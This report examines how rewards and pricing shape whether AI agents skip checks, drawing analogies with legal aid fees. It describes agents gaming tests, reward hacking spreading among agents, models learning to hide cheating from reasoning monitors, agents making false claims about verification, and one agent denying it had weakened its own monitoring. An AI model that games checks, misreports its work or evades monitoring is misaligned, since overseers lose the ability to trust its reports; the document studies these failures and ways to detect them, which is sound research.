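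| Problems | Training | Correct answers | Tokens per answer | Tokens between self-checking words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school | None | 91.7% | 1,344 | 105 |
| Grade school | Correctness reward | 92.9% | 1,566 | 98 |
| Grade school | Correctness and brevity reward | 86.0% | 420 | 814 |
| Competition | None | 48.3% | 10,460 | 85 |
| Competition | Correctness reward | 50.4% | 10,165 | 82 |
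| Competition | Correctness and brevity reward | 50.0% | 8,050 | 99 |

With the correctness reward alone, self-checking words became slightly more frequent. On grade-school problems, adding the brevity bonus cut them from about 16 per answer to about 0.5. On competition problems, they fell only from about 124 to 81.

The bonus for a correct answer was

1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

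where "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem. A wrong answer earned the same bonus, up to a maximum of 0.5. A correct answer also earned 1 point for being correct, so the shortest attempt was worth 2 points if correct and 0.5 if wrong.

Suppose an extra check takes up a tenth of the range between the shortest and longest attempts. A correct answer with the check is then worth 1.9 points. If the short answer has a 93% chance of being correct, the check increases the expected reward only if it raises that chance above 99.6%. If the chance is 50%, the check only has to raise it to about 54%. This fits the table, where self-checking nearly vanished on the problems the model usually got right.

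Like unpaid hours in legal aid, the brevity bonus discourages extra work. The experiment changed nothing else about the reward, so it is strong evidence that penalizing extra work can reduce self-checking, at least in a model of this size (7 billion parameters). But counting words is a crude way to measure checking. The lost checks also lowered measured accuracy on the easy problems by about seven points, so a developer would notice the loss.

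Some of the original self-checking was wasted effort. Before running this comparison, the researchers used another model to find where each solution first reached the correct answer, and deleted the reasoning after that point. This removed about 24% of the text and barely changed average accuracy, which went from 80.4% to 80.6%. Some Scottish solicitors similarly said they had interviewed far too many witnesses under hourly pay.

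A length penalty first helped the code-judging agent, then hurt it. With the penalty always on, the agent's median attempt shrank from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, and its success at finding faults peaked at 62.3%, partly because attempts no longer ran out of time. When attempts shrank further, to 12,900 tokens, success fell to 59.1% and the typical number of turns fell from ten to seven. The penalty cut into useful work even though it applied only to successful attempts that were longer than most others.

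Other studies are more reassuring. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) found that backtracking became less common during training with length-based rewards, while the proportion of verification stayed stable. Answers also became shorter, so a stable proportion could still mean fewer checks in total. According to *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), wrong answers tend to contain excessive reflection. The same study found more reflection on complex problems, which models are more likely to get wrong, so this doesn't prove that the reflection was useless.

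An agent can also check less because it has learned when checking is worthwhile. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide whether another agent had completed a computer task. The judge could rely on screenshots or ask for an inspection of the computer itself. Skipping the inspection increased both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. When they used the judge to train another agent, the judge asked for inspections in 4.28% of cases and agreed with the true outcome in 81.4%. An untrained judge asked for them in 5.70% of cases and agreed in 77.8%.

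The trained judge was also better at choosing what to inspect, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. But it shows why fewer checks, like fewer recorded hours, are weak evidence of harm by themselves.

### Changing the price of a check in a prompt

Researchers can also test different payoffs by describing them in a prompt, without retraining the model. In Malenfant's game, where agents pay to check each other's tasks for danger, raising the price from 0.15 to 0.40 cut GPT-5.6 Sol's checking rate from 98.9% to 4.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 always checked when checking was free but only 13.3% of the time at a price of 0.40, and the team's success rate fell from 93.3% to zero.

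These tests changed only the payoff, as a good study of legal fees would. But when each check deducted more than 0.30 from the score, the whole team scored higher by skipping the checks than by doing them. Models that stopped checking when the deduction was 0.40 were doing what the scoring rule rewarded. The problem was that the rule gave too little weight to avoiding danger.

Another result from the same research is closer to skipped work. The automated procedure that rewrote Muse Spark 1.1's instructions also wrote three sets for Opus, and the team succeeded every time with each set. Opus checked for danger at every opportunity with one set, but with the other two it almost never checked and relied on the same pattern as Muse Spark. When Malenfant removed or reversed that pattern, the team with the checking instructions still succeeded every time, while the other two sets failed as Muse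 Spark's had.

All three sets came from the same procedure and objective, so the outcome reward allowed the omission but did not make it inevitable. A developer who kept whichever version scored best would have had to choose between them at random or by another measure, such as cost, which would favour fewer checks.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tested language models as both sellers and customers in markets for services that buyers can't judge. Unless sellers were liable for inadequate treatment, no market interaction succeeded, whatever objective the researchers gave the models. The sellers set prices too high, and the customers did not trust them. When the rules gave buyers little protection, human markets did much better than the model markets.

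Because the model customers stayed away, this part of the experiment shows little about whether model sellers would skimp on work. Liability solved the problem, as it had in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment with students. But the models interacted only once, so sellers could not build a reputation, and the models were older than those in use now.

### Cheating when the tests are wrong

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating by altering the tests for coding tasks to contradict the instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions over the tests, so an agent could pass only by disobeying the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a set of shorter programming problems altered in the same way.

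The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often the models cheated. On another set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest wording and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the software projects, an option to hand a faulty task back to a person cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. The models were already trained, so none of these tests changed the reward. The results show how often a model will put passing a test ahead of the user's instructions, but not which kind of reward produced this behavior.

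In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used problems from the same collection to study teams of agents. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running a model called gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent was told not to cheat and could stop and report the faulty test. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted, labeled by whether the automated check had accepted it.

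When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it. Telling agents what would count as accepted was the closest these experiments came to changing what triggers a payment, although acceptance earned the agents nothing.

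When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

The same cheat spread much more often with an accepted label than with a rejected one, which suggests that agents took the accepted label as permission. But many agents copied rejected cheats too, and no honest solution could pass the faulty test, so agents may simply have been copying code that worked.

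Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap could arise because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead its neighbours to cheat.

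The habit did not last in the networks. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat in the same conversation, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

These findings may not carry over to skipped work. Agents can copy a cheat they see in a teammate's code, but a skipped check usually leaves nothing to copy. Agents might still learn from a shared record that brief work gets accepted, but Vaid did not test this.

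### Cheating and concealment learned in training

Vaid's agents learned nothing permanent because their underlying models did not change. Training can have more lasting effects. Vaid cites several training studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's training environments, as evidence that reward hacking learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones. A model that has learned to reward hack might also become less careful about checks that nobody scores, but a tendency to cheat is only indirect evidence of that.

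The best evidence on misreporting comes from studies that changed the reward. As Vaid recounts, Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor to check a model's reasoning for cheating on coding tasks. When they made the monitor's output part of the reward and trained the model heavily, it kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed its intent. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that models could learn to conceal cheating even when the penalty applied only to their final actions. The Legal Aid Board's file checklists created a milder form of this risk, since lawyers could satisfy them by writing fuller notes.

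## Unchecked work by AI agents in use

Skipped work by AI agents is easiest to look for in software, because experienced programmers can review code that an automatic test has already scored. When programmers reviewed code that had passed, they rejected about half of it. Some of their objections were about style, though, and finished code rarely shows whether an agent skipped a check, did it badly or didn't know it was needed.

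### Code that passed its tests

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task. The agent's code passed the tests written for the human solution in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 attempts, each at a different task, and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without more work.

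One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The human tests ran the function on sample texts and compared the results with the right answers. They could not show whether the agent had explained the function for other programmers or written tests of its own, which the project also expected. METR's staff found these defects:

| Defect | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
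|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the agent's own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The second row is the closest to skipped checking, since programmers write tests partly to find out whether their code works. METR had spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, mainly on testing and on how to submit its work, so the agent had at least been told about testing. But only four of the attempts had passed. If 40% of all passing attempts lacked proper tests, there would still be a 2.6% chance that all four did.

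METR estimated that the four passing attempts needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken. The estimate is rough because METR's staff compared the agent's code with the human solution and did not ask the maintainers. A developer who relied only on the tests would not have known that this work remained.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is larger and used real maintainers. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects with tests for each. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted. METR did not tell them who had written each change.

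The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which their own projects had previously accepted. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even with this adjustment, the rejection rate for agthe agents' changes that had passed the tests was roughly half. The result was similar under a looser standard, which counted a change as good if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard.

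Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written. The first two suggest that the agent skipped a check. An agent that breaks other code may not have read the files that depend on its repair, or it may have read them and misjudged the effect. Code that is too long or ignores a project's conventions has a real defect, but not one that suggests a skipped check. The share of passing work with a serious missed check is therefore lower than half.

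The defects also became less serious in newer models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many changes went from failing the tests to having only poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer's comments.

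In the 2026 study, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had properly asked the agents to write any. The study therefore can't show whether newer agents still leave out tests, as all four passing attempts did in 2025.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark because SWE-bench Verified is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. Contamination could inflate test scores, but it would not easily explain the maintainers' rejections, since an agent that remembered the accepted solution should have satisfied them too.

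Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected good work on only one problem. In this sample, the tests were much more likely to pass work that maintainers would reject than to fail work they would accept.

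### Failures that raise no alarm

Researchers can also read the record of what an agent did, which may show a missing check directly. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents share a task, for example with one writing code and another reviewing it. They worked out 14 kinds of failure with the help of six human experts and applied them to 1,642 records. Three of the 14 concern checking:

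| Kind of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| No verification, or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

Incorrect verification was slightly more common than missing or incomplete verification. Many of the systems had an agent to check the work, but its checks were often superficial. One such agent confirmed that a chess program would compile but did not check whether it followed the rules of chess. The Legal Aid Board's file checklists had the same weakness.

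Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how people design the systems, not only from the limits of the models. Even a very capable model may produce a superficial review if the designer doesn't specify what the review should cover. That would be a problem with the instructions, regardless of how the model was rewarded in training.

The problem has persisted with better models. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same 14 categories to agents that could consult a stronger model. Verification failures remained common on SWE-bench problems in every version of the system. When the agent did not choose when to consult the stronger model, it also frequently ignored the advice.

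*MAESTRO* (2026) found that about 75% of failures in the multi-agent systems it tested produced no error message and became apparent only when somebody read the output. An automatic monitor that looked for crashes would have missed these. One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, mostly failed by giving answers without enough detail. Using other models as judges did not fully solve the problem of detecting failures, because their assessments of what had gone wrong differed even when they were given the same answer and the same correct solution.

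These studies probably miss much of the skipped work. *Ask Your Advisor* classified only failed attempts, so an agent that skipped an important check and happened to succeed would not appear in its figures. The equivalent in legal aid would be to look for uninterviewed witnesses only in cases that clients lost. In Cemri and colleagues' records, 23.5% of failures involved checking, but this is a share of failures, not the share of tasks with a missing check. A system that fails on many tasks could have a low percentage because it makes many other mistakes.

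### False claims about checks

An omission is harder to find when the agent reports that the work was done. AI Digest runs a project where AI agents pursue open-ended goals together, and its *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an example. The agents had built an online tool and were writing to charities about it. When one charity, Heifer, replied that it couldn't accept their request, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool.

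The Claude models repeated and embellished this claim across dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, although another AI model, o3, had run the test. At one point it attributed the testing to a senior director at Heifer. Someone at GiveDirectly might reasonably have decided that the tool needed no further checks.

AI Digest thinks the first false claim was a reasoning error, which the other agents accepted without checking the original email. Nobody was scoring the agents on persuading a charity, although habits from earlier training may have contributed. In another case, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had falsely denied weakening its own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

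Both cases are well documented, but both were published because they were striking, so they can't show how often agents make such claims. To estimate that, researchers could take a random sample of reports in which agents said they had checked something, and compare each report with the record of what the agent did. This would be easier than checking a lawyer's account, because developers can keep a log of every file an agent opens and every test it runs.

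### Paying per resolved conversation

Some companies now sell AI customer-service agents to businesses for a fixed price per resolved conversation. This is the closest commercial match to a fixed fee in legal aid, because the seller receives the same amount however much work the agent did, and the business pays for an answer that affects its customer.

Intercom charges $0.99 when its agent, Fin, resolves a conversation. According to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution". A business pays once per conversation, even if the customer asks several questions. If Fin's last message was a question and the customer never replies, the business pays nothing.

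Suppose a customer asks whether a refund has gone through, and the agent can either check the customer's account or give a general answer about how long refunds take. If the check costs the seller three cents and a billable resolution earns $0.99, the check pays for itself only if it raises the chance of a billable resolution by just over three percentage points (0.03/0.99). A customer who finds the general answer plausible will leave whether or not the agent checks, and the seller earns the same $0.99.

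For payment purposes, a customer's silence counts as a resolution. This includes a customer who is annoyed by the answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. A business can also have to pay if a customer asks for a person, Fin first asks for some details, and the customer then gives up. Elsewhere on the same page, Sher tells businesses that they pay nothing if a customer explicitly asks for a person.

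Intercom cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. This gives Intercom a reason to get answers right that Scottish solicitors on the fixed payment did not have. But the charge stands if the customer starts a new conversation, phones the company or shops elsewhere. A new conversation could even earn Intercom a second fee, much as separate applications seem to have done for solicitors in Scotland.

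Fin can also sort potential buyers for a company's sales team. Intercom charges $9.99 for each person Fin classes as meeting the company's criteria and $0.99 for each person it rejects. Intercom therefore earns about ten times as much when Fin accepts someone, but the company using Fin sets the criteria, and its salespeople will soon notice if many of the prospects are poor.

Zendesk, another seller, sorts conversations into tiers and does not charge when its agent helps but a person finishes the job. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, since May 2026 it has separated "contained" resolutions, which the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up, from "verified" ones, which need further signs that the outcome was complete and satisfactory.

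Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which describes the system before the new tiers, says that a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent satisfied the request. This should catch irrelevant answers. But if the agent tells a customer that a parcel is on its way without looking it up, the answer may read just as well as a correct one, and a checker that sees only the conversation can't tell the difference. Zendesk also runs the checker that determines its own income, although it would lose customers if it overcharged too obviously.

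Shekhar (2026), who co-founded Robylon, a seller of a competing agent, criticises this arrangement in *The Hidden Cost of Zendesk's 72-Hour "Automated Resolution"*. He says counted resolutions exceed satisfied customers by 15% to 30%, but attributes the figure to unnamed buyers and gives no data. He also says Zendesk now bills only for verified resolutions, which is more believable because it favours his competitor.

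Intercom lets businesses open every conversation they are charged for, which legal aid payers can't do. But Sher describes no procedure for disputing a charge, and the businesses' customers, who know best whether an answer worked, can affect the bill only by replying.

Sellers' own figures are little help in judging quality. Salesforce says its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site, but that figure doesn't measure how many customers received a correct answer. To find out, independent reviewers would need to check the answers in a random sample of resolved conversations against the customers' records, and ask the customers some weeks later whether the problem had gone away. The sellers' pages and Shekhar's post include no such review.

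The comparison with legal aid is also weaker than the price makes it seem. The $0.99 goes to the company, not to the agent, so the price can affect the agent's behaviour only through people, for example if engineers train it to produce more billable resolutions or limit its lookups to save money. The sellers don't say in their pricing descriptions whether they do either. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a parcel will usually find out within days, while a client who pleads guilty may never learn what an investigation would have found.

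### Lack of ability, instructions or reward

None of this evidence shows that rewards caused the missing checks. METR compared finished code, Cemri and colleagues compared records of failures, and neither varied how developers had trained the models. An agent might leave out a check because it can't do it well, because nobody asked for it, or because training gave it no reason to. A developer could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

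| Change | Agent lacks the ability | Nobody asked for the check | Training discouraged the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the check explicitly | Still missing or poor | Check appears | Check may appear, at least while the request stands |
| Test a copy saved before outcome training | Check missing there too | Check missing there too | Earlier copy checks more often |
| Retrain without a penalty on length or cost | Little change | Little change | More checks, if the penalty was the cause |

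The middle row is the most informative, but it usually requires access to models that companies keep private. It also requires tasks where reviewers already know which checks matter, because an agent that checks less after training may have dropped only useless checks.

Lack of ability is also hard to separate completely from the effects of reward. If an outcome reward never depends on a certain check, the agent gets little practice at it and may remain bad at it. METR similarly suggests that models trained on automatically scored tasks may improve most at what the scores measure. An agent that fails to write good tests even when asked might therefore lack the ability because of how developers rewarded it. To test this, developers could train two copies of an agent for equally long on the same tasks, reward only one for good tests, and then ask both to write tests for new code.

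The age of the evidence adds to the uncertainty. METR's first study used a single model from early 2025, and its second included no models newer than late 2025. Both covered a few large projects with demanding standards, and the first chose tasks with many human-written tests. Agents might do better on simpler projects, or worse on work that has no tests.

Sellers of customer-service agents could measure the effect of payment more directly with a version of Lee's study. A company that offers both a flat subscription and a price per resolution could switch a random group of willing businesses from one to the other while keeping the underlying model the same. If its staff then adjusted the agents to suit the new price, reviewers could compare how often each group's agents checked customer records before answering and how often customers returned with the same problem.

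## Audits and reward designs tested on AI agents

AI developers have tried versions of many legal aid safeguards, including checklists, surprise tests and audits. They can run better experiments than legal aid payers, because they can train the same model twice under different rules. But most of their experiments measure cheating or answer quality, and few measure whether an agent skipped a check.

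### Tests the agent can't see

A developer can keep some tests secret and run them after the agent has finished. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 programming tasks, the largest of which was to build the core of an operating system. The agents could run the visible tests, which covered each feature separately. The secret tests combined features, as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a secret test would do both in one query. The instructions said that the features had to work together, so a careful agent had reason to check this.

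The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's average pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the secret tests. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code. It was 100 points on tasks that needed more than 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no secret ones.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to show that an agent hacked the reward. The agent may have tried to make the features work together and failed. Some cases were clearly reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the visible tests.

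Secret tests are less effective when they resemble the visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Claude Code attempted 145 problems with sound tests, and seven of its solutions passed the visible tests without properly solving the problem. The secret tests caught four of the seven. Two honest attempts also failed the secret tests. Both sets of tests came from the same source, so they had the same gaps.

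Secret tests also can't show where a solution came from. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of training a model, describes agents that were supposed to repair a program but instead downloaded the published repair, which would pass secret tests too.

Developers can also make the reward depend on tests of earlier work. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents build on their own earlier code, and most steps include tests of what the agent built before. An agent generally can't earn the reward for a new feature if it breaks an old one, so it has an incentive to check that the old features still work.

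The closest legal aid equivalent of a secret test is the actor who posed as a client in the English trial, because the researchers knew what a careful adviser would have found out.

### Written criteria and unreliable graders

Work such as medical advice has no test suite, so developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for each task. A grader, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose "asks about allergies" has a weight of 3, "names a suitable drug" 2 and "uses clear language" 1. An answer that meets only the last two earns 3/6, or 0.5.

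Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of a small model with either a cheap, weak grader or a stronger one, and kept everything else the same. Three leading models formed a panel that took no part in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

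| Subject and grader | Share rejected at the start | Share rejected at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak grader | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21% throughout | 15–21% throughout |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

On a separate medical benchmark, the model with the weak grader lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450, while the model with the strong grader kept improving.

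The weak grader did not look especially bad before training. On the untrained model's answers, it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. But training reinforces whatever the grader wrongly accepts, so its accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts its accuracy on answers from a model trained to score well with it.

In about a third of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the model had met only some of them. For example, if a criterion requires checking both the dose and possible interactions with other drugs, a model can get credit for checking only the dose. Splitting such criteria into separate ones might help.

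Even with a stronger grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers only when they used the criteria. When they judged overall quality without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less relevant. Many of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, much as the Legal Aid Board's file checklists gave lawyers credit for writing down witnesses' names even if they called none of them.

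Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make the scoring criteria harder to exploit by leaving out a random selection at each training step. The model's 16 attempts at a task were all scored on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable. On science questions, a stronger judge's score for the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used all the criteria, and still fell 16.4 points when training left out about half. Late in training, the model averaged 50.4% with all the criteria and 57.4% with about half left out. On medical questions, the benefit was only 2 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training begins, and developers could combine the two methods.

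### Rewarding the steps

The best training result for process rewards still comes from the search agent experiment described earlier, but it relied on a simulator that could calculate what the evidence supported. Most real tasks have no such simulator, so developers train a model to grade the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these graders can be biased and that agents can learn to exploit them.

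*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends scoring the steps and the result separately. If an agent finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a login, it gets full credit for the steps and none for the result. Separate scores could also reveal when an agent places the right order without checking the delivery address and happens to get it right, but only if the criteria for the steps mention the address.

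Many developers deliberately leave an agent's steps out of its score. *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents, does not score actions that only read information, because an agent can reach the right result by reading different things. *Anchor* (2026) scores only the final state of a company's business software. This avoids penalising an agent for an unusual but sensible method, but the agent gains nothing from looking up a customer's earlier orders unless doing so changes the result.

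Checking an agent's progress more often can help even without training. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), having a model check the agent's work every five steps instead of only at the end raised the agent's success rate from 24.9% to 26.5% on one set of tasks and from 54.0% to 54.9% on another. These gains are small and don't show what would happen if the same model supplied the reward.

The legal aid counterpart is Scotland's hourly pay before 1999, which rewarded witness interviews whether or not the case needed them.

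### Reviewing a sample in depth

A developer can also choose finished tasks at random and have people or a capable model examine each one closely, as peer reviewers do with legal aid files. METR's study of software maintainers comes closest to this, and found that about half the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept.

Models cost less than human reviewers, and some evidence suggests they can recognise cheating. Gabor and colleagues gave GPT-5 each problem and the agent's final code, and asked whether the solution was honest. On problems with sound tests, it missed no known case of cheating and raised one false alarm. On problems with faulty tests, it missed two cases, though these were harder to classify. The data contained only about a dozen confirmed cases, so GPT-5's real error rate is very uncertain.

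People reviewed 27 cases flagged as suspicious and spot-checked some of the others, so they could have missed cheating that wasn't flagged. If they had read a random sample of 150 unflagged solutions and found no cheating, the true rate among unflagged solutions would probably have been below 2%.

GPT-5 received the final code but not the steps that led to it. The code is often enough to spot an answer copied from a test, because the answer appears in it, but it doesn't show whether a check was skipped. A reviewer looking for skipped checks needs the full record and a good idea of which checks the task required. Nobody seems to have measured how well a model can do this. The detection rate also matters for deterrence, since a developer whose reviewers miss half the defects has to audit twice as many results to get the same deterrent effect.

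### Rewarding honest reports

An agent usually has more information than a reviewer about what it did, so a developer could reward it for admitting what it left out. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a request, the model was instructed to write a "confession" listing everything the answer should have done, whether it had done each thing, and any doubts. A separate grader scored the confession for honesty and completeness. Nothing in the confession affected the reward for the answer, so the model could admit to cheating without losing that reward.

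OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of all cases. Because the total includes cases where the model behaved well, the share of breaches it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about one in nine if it broke them in 40% of cases, and almost half if it broke them in only 10%.

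One experiment used a grader that was bad at counting words. A task asked for sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. The grader often accepted these labels. The same grader also scored the confessions, yet they became more honest during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

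In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) think this happened because telling the truth is easier than inventing a convincing lie. Suppose the grader accepts a false denial half the time, but accepts an honest admission backed by evidence 90% of the time. The model then gets more reward on average by being honest, even though the grader is easy to fool. Writing sentences of exactly the right length is much harder than admitting that they are the wrong length, so the model had different incentives when answering and when confessing.

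When the model failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood the instructions or not noticed its mistake. This seriously limits what confessions can reveal about skipped checks, because an agent that never thought of reading a related file is unlikely to list it among the things it should have done. A developer can ask about that file directly, but only after realising that it matters. Barak and colleagues accept that a model may honestly answer their questions and still leave out things they did not know to ask about. In many of their tests, a monitor that read the model's reasoning did better than one that read its confession.

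Confessions also leave the reward for skipping work unchanged, so they can reveal skipped work but not discourage it. California's new law similarly lets contract administrators ask lawyers to list the cases in which they never met the client outside court. But unlike OpenAI's model, which lost nothing by confessing, a lawyer who answers honestly could lose the contract.

### Evidence that a check took place

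A developer can ask for the output of an agent's check instead of relying on the agent's account of it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) classifies agents' checks of their own work by whether the computer's output exposes an error, supports the work or gives no usable result. The agent's opinion of its work doesn't count. But a successful check counts as support even if it covers only one of several requirements, so an agent could run only the easiest test and still have real output that supports its work.

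Wang and colleagues trained a judge for computer tasks that deals with part of this problem. It first lists what must be true for the task to have succeeded, then marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If unresolved items prevent a verdict, it can send a second agent to make an inspection of the computer that the agent under review doesn't control. It keeps the list for the next round. If the judge leaves a requirement off the list, nobody will check it.

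Rewarding evidence worked for the agent that judged programs, but that method can only reward an agent for finding a fault, not for searching carefully and finding none.

A legal aid payer could ask for a witness's statement instead of a note that the lawyer interviewed the witness. But the right document can be on file even when a lawyer did the work badly, as in the case of the asylum seeker who disputed the statement his solicitor submitted.

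### Proofs that a computer can check

For some kinds of software, a developer can verify directly that the work was thorough by using a formal proof. The proof covers every input that its statement describes, and a small, trusted program checks each step. If the agent skips a case, the checker rejects the proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced with Theorem, a formal verification company. The researchers began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. They turned each test into a formal statement that the compiled program would finish normally on every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

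Claude's no-crash proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is too much to review by hand, but people who trust Rocq and the statements it checked don't need to. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed.

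The proofs assume that each program does one thing at a time on a simplified model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. They cover only crashes and similar failures, so a payroll program could have a valid proof and still pay everyone twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says that such logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools look for.

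The software around a program proved correct can also fail. The jmason.ie blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a tester who ran such a program 105 million times. The program itself had no memory errors, but the tester found two bugs in areas the proofs did not cover.

A proof can also be valid but prove the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a test in which an AI system translated mathematics into formal language. The original text contained the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system's translation required x to be a whole number, and no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In formal logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is impossible, so the translated claim could be proved even though the original was false.

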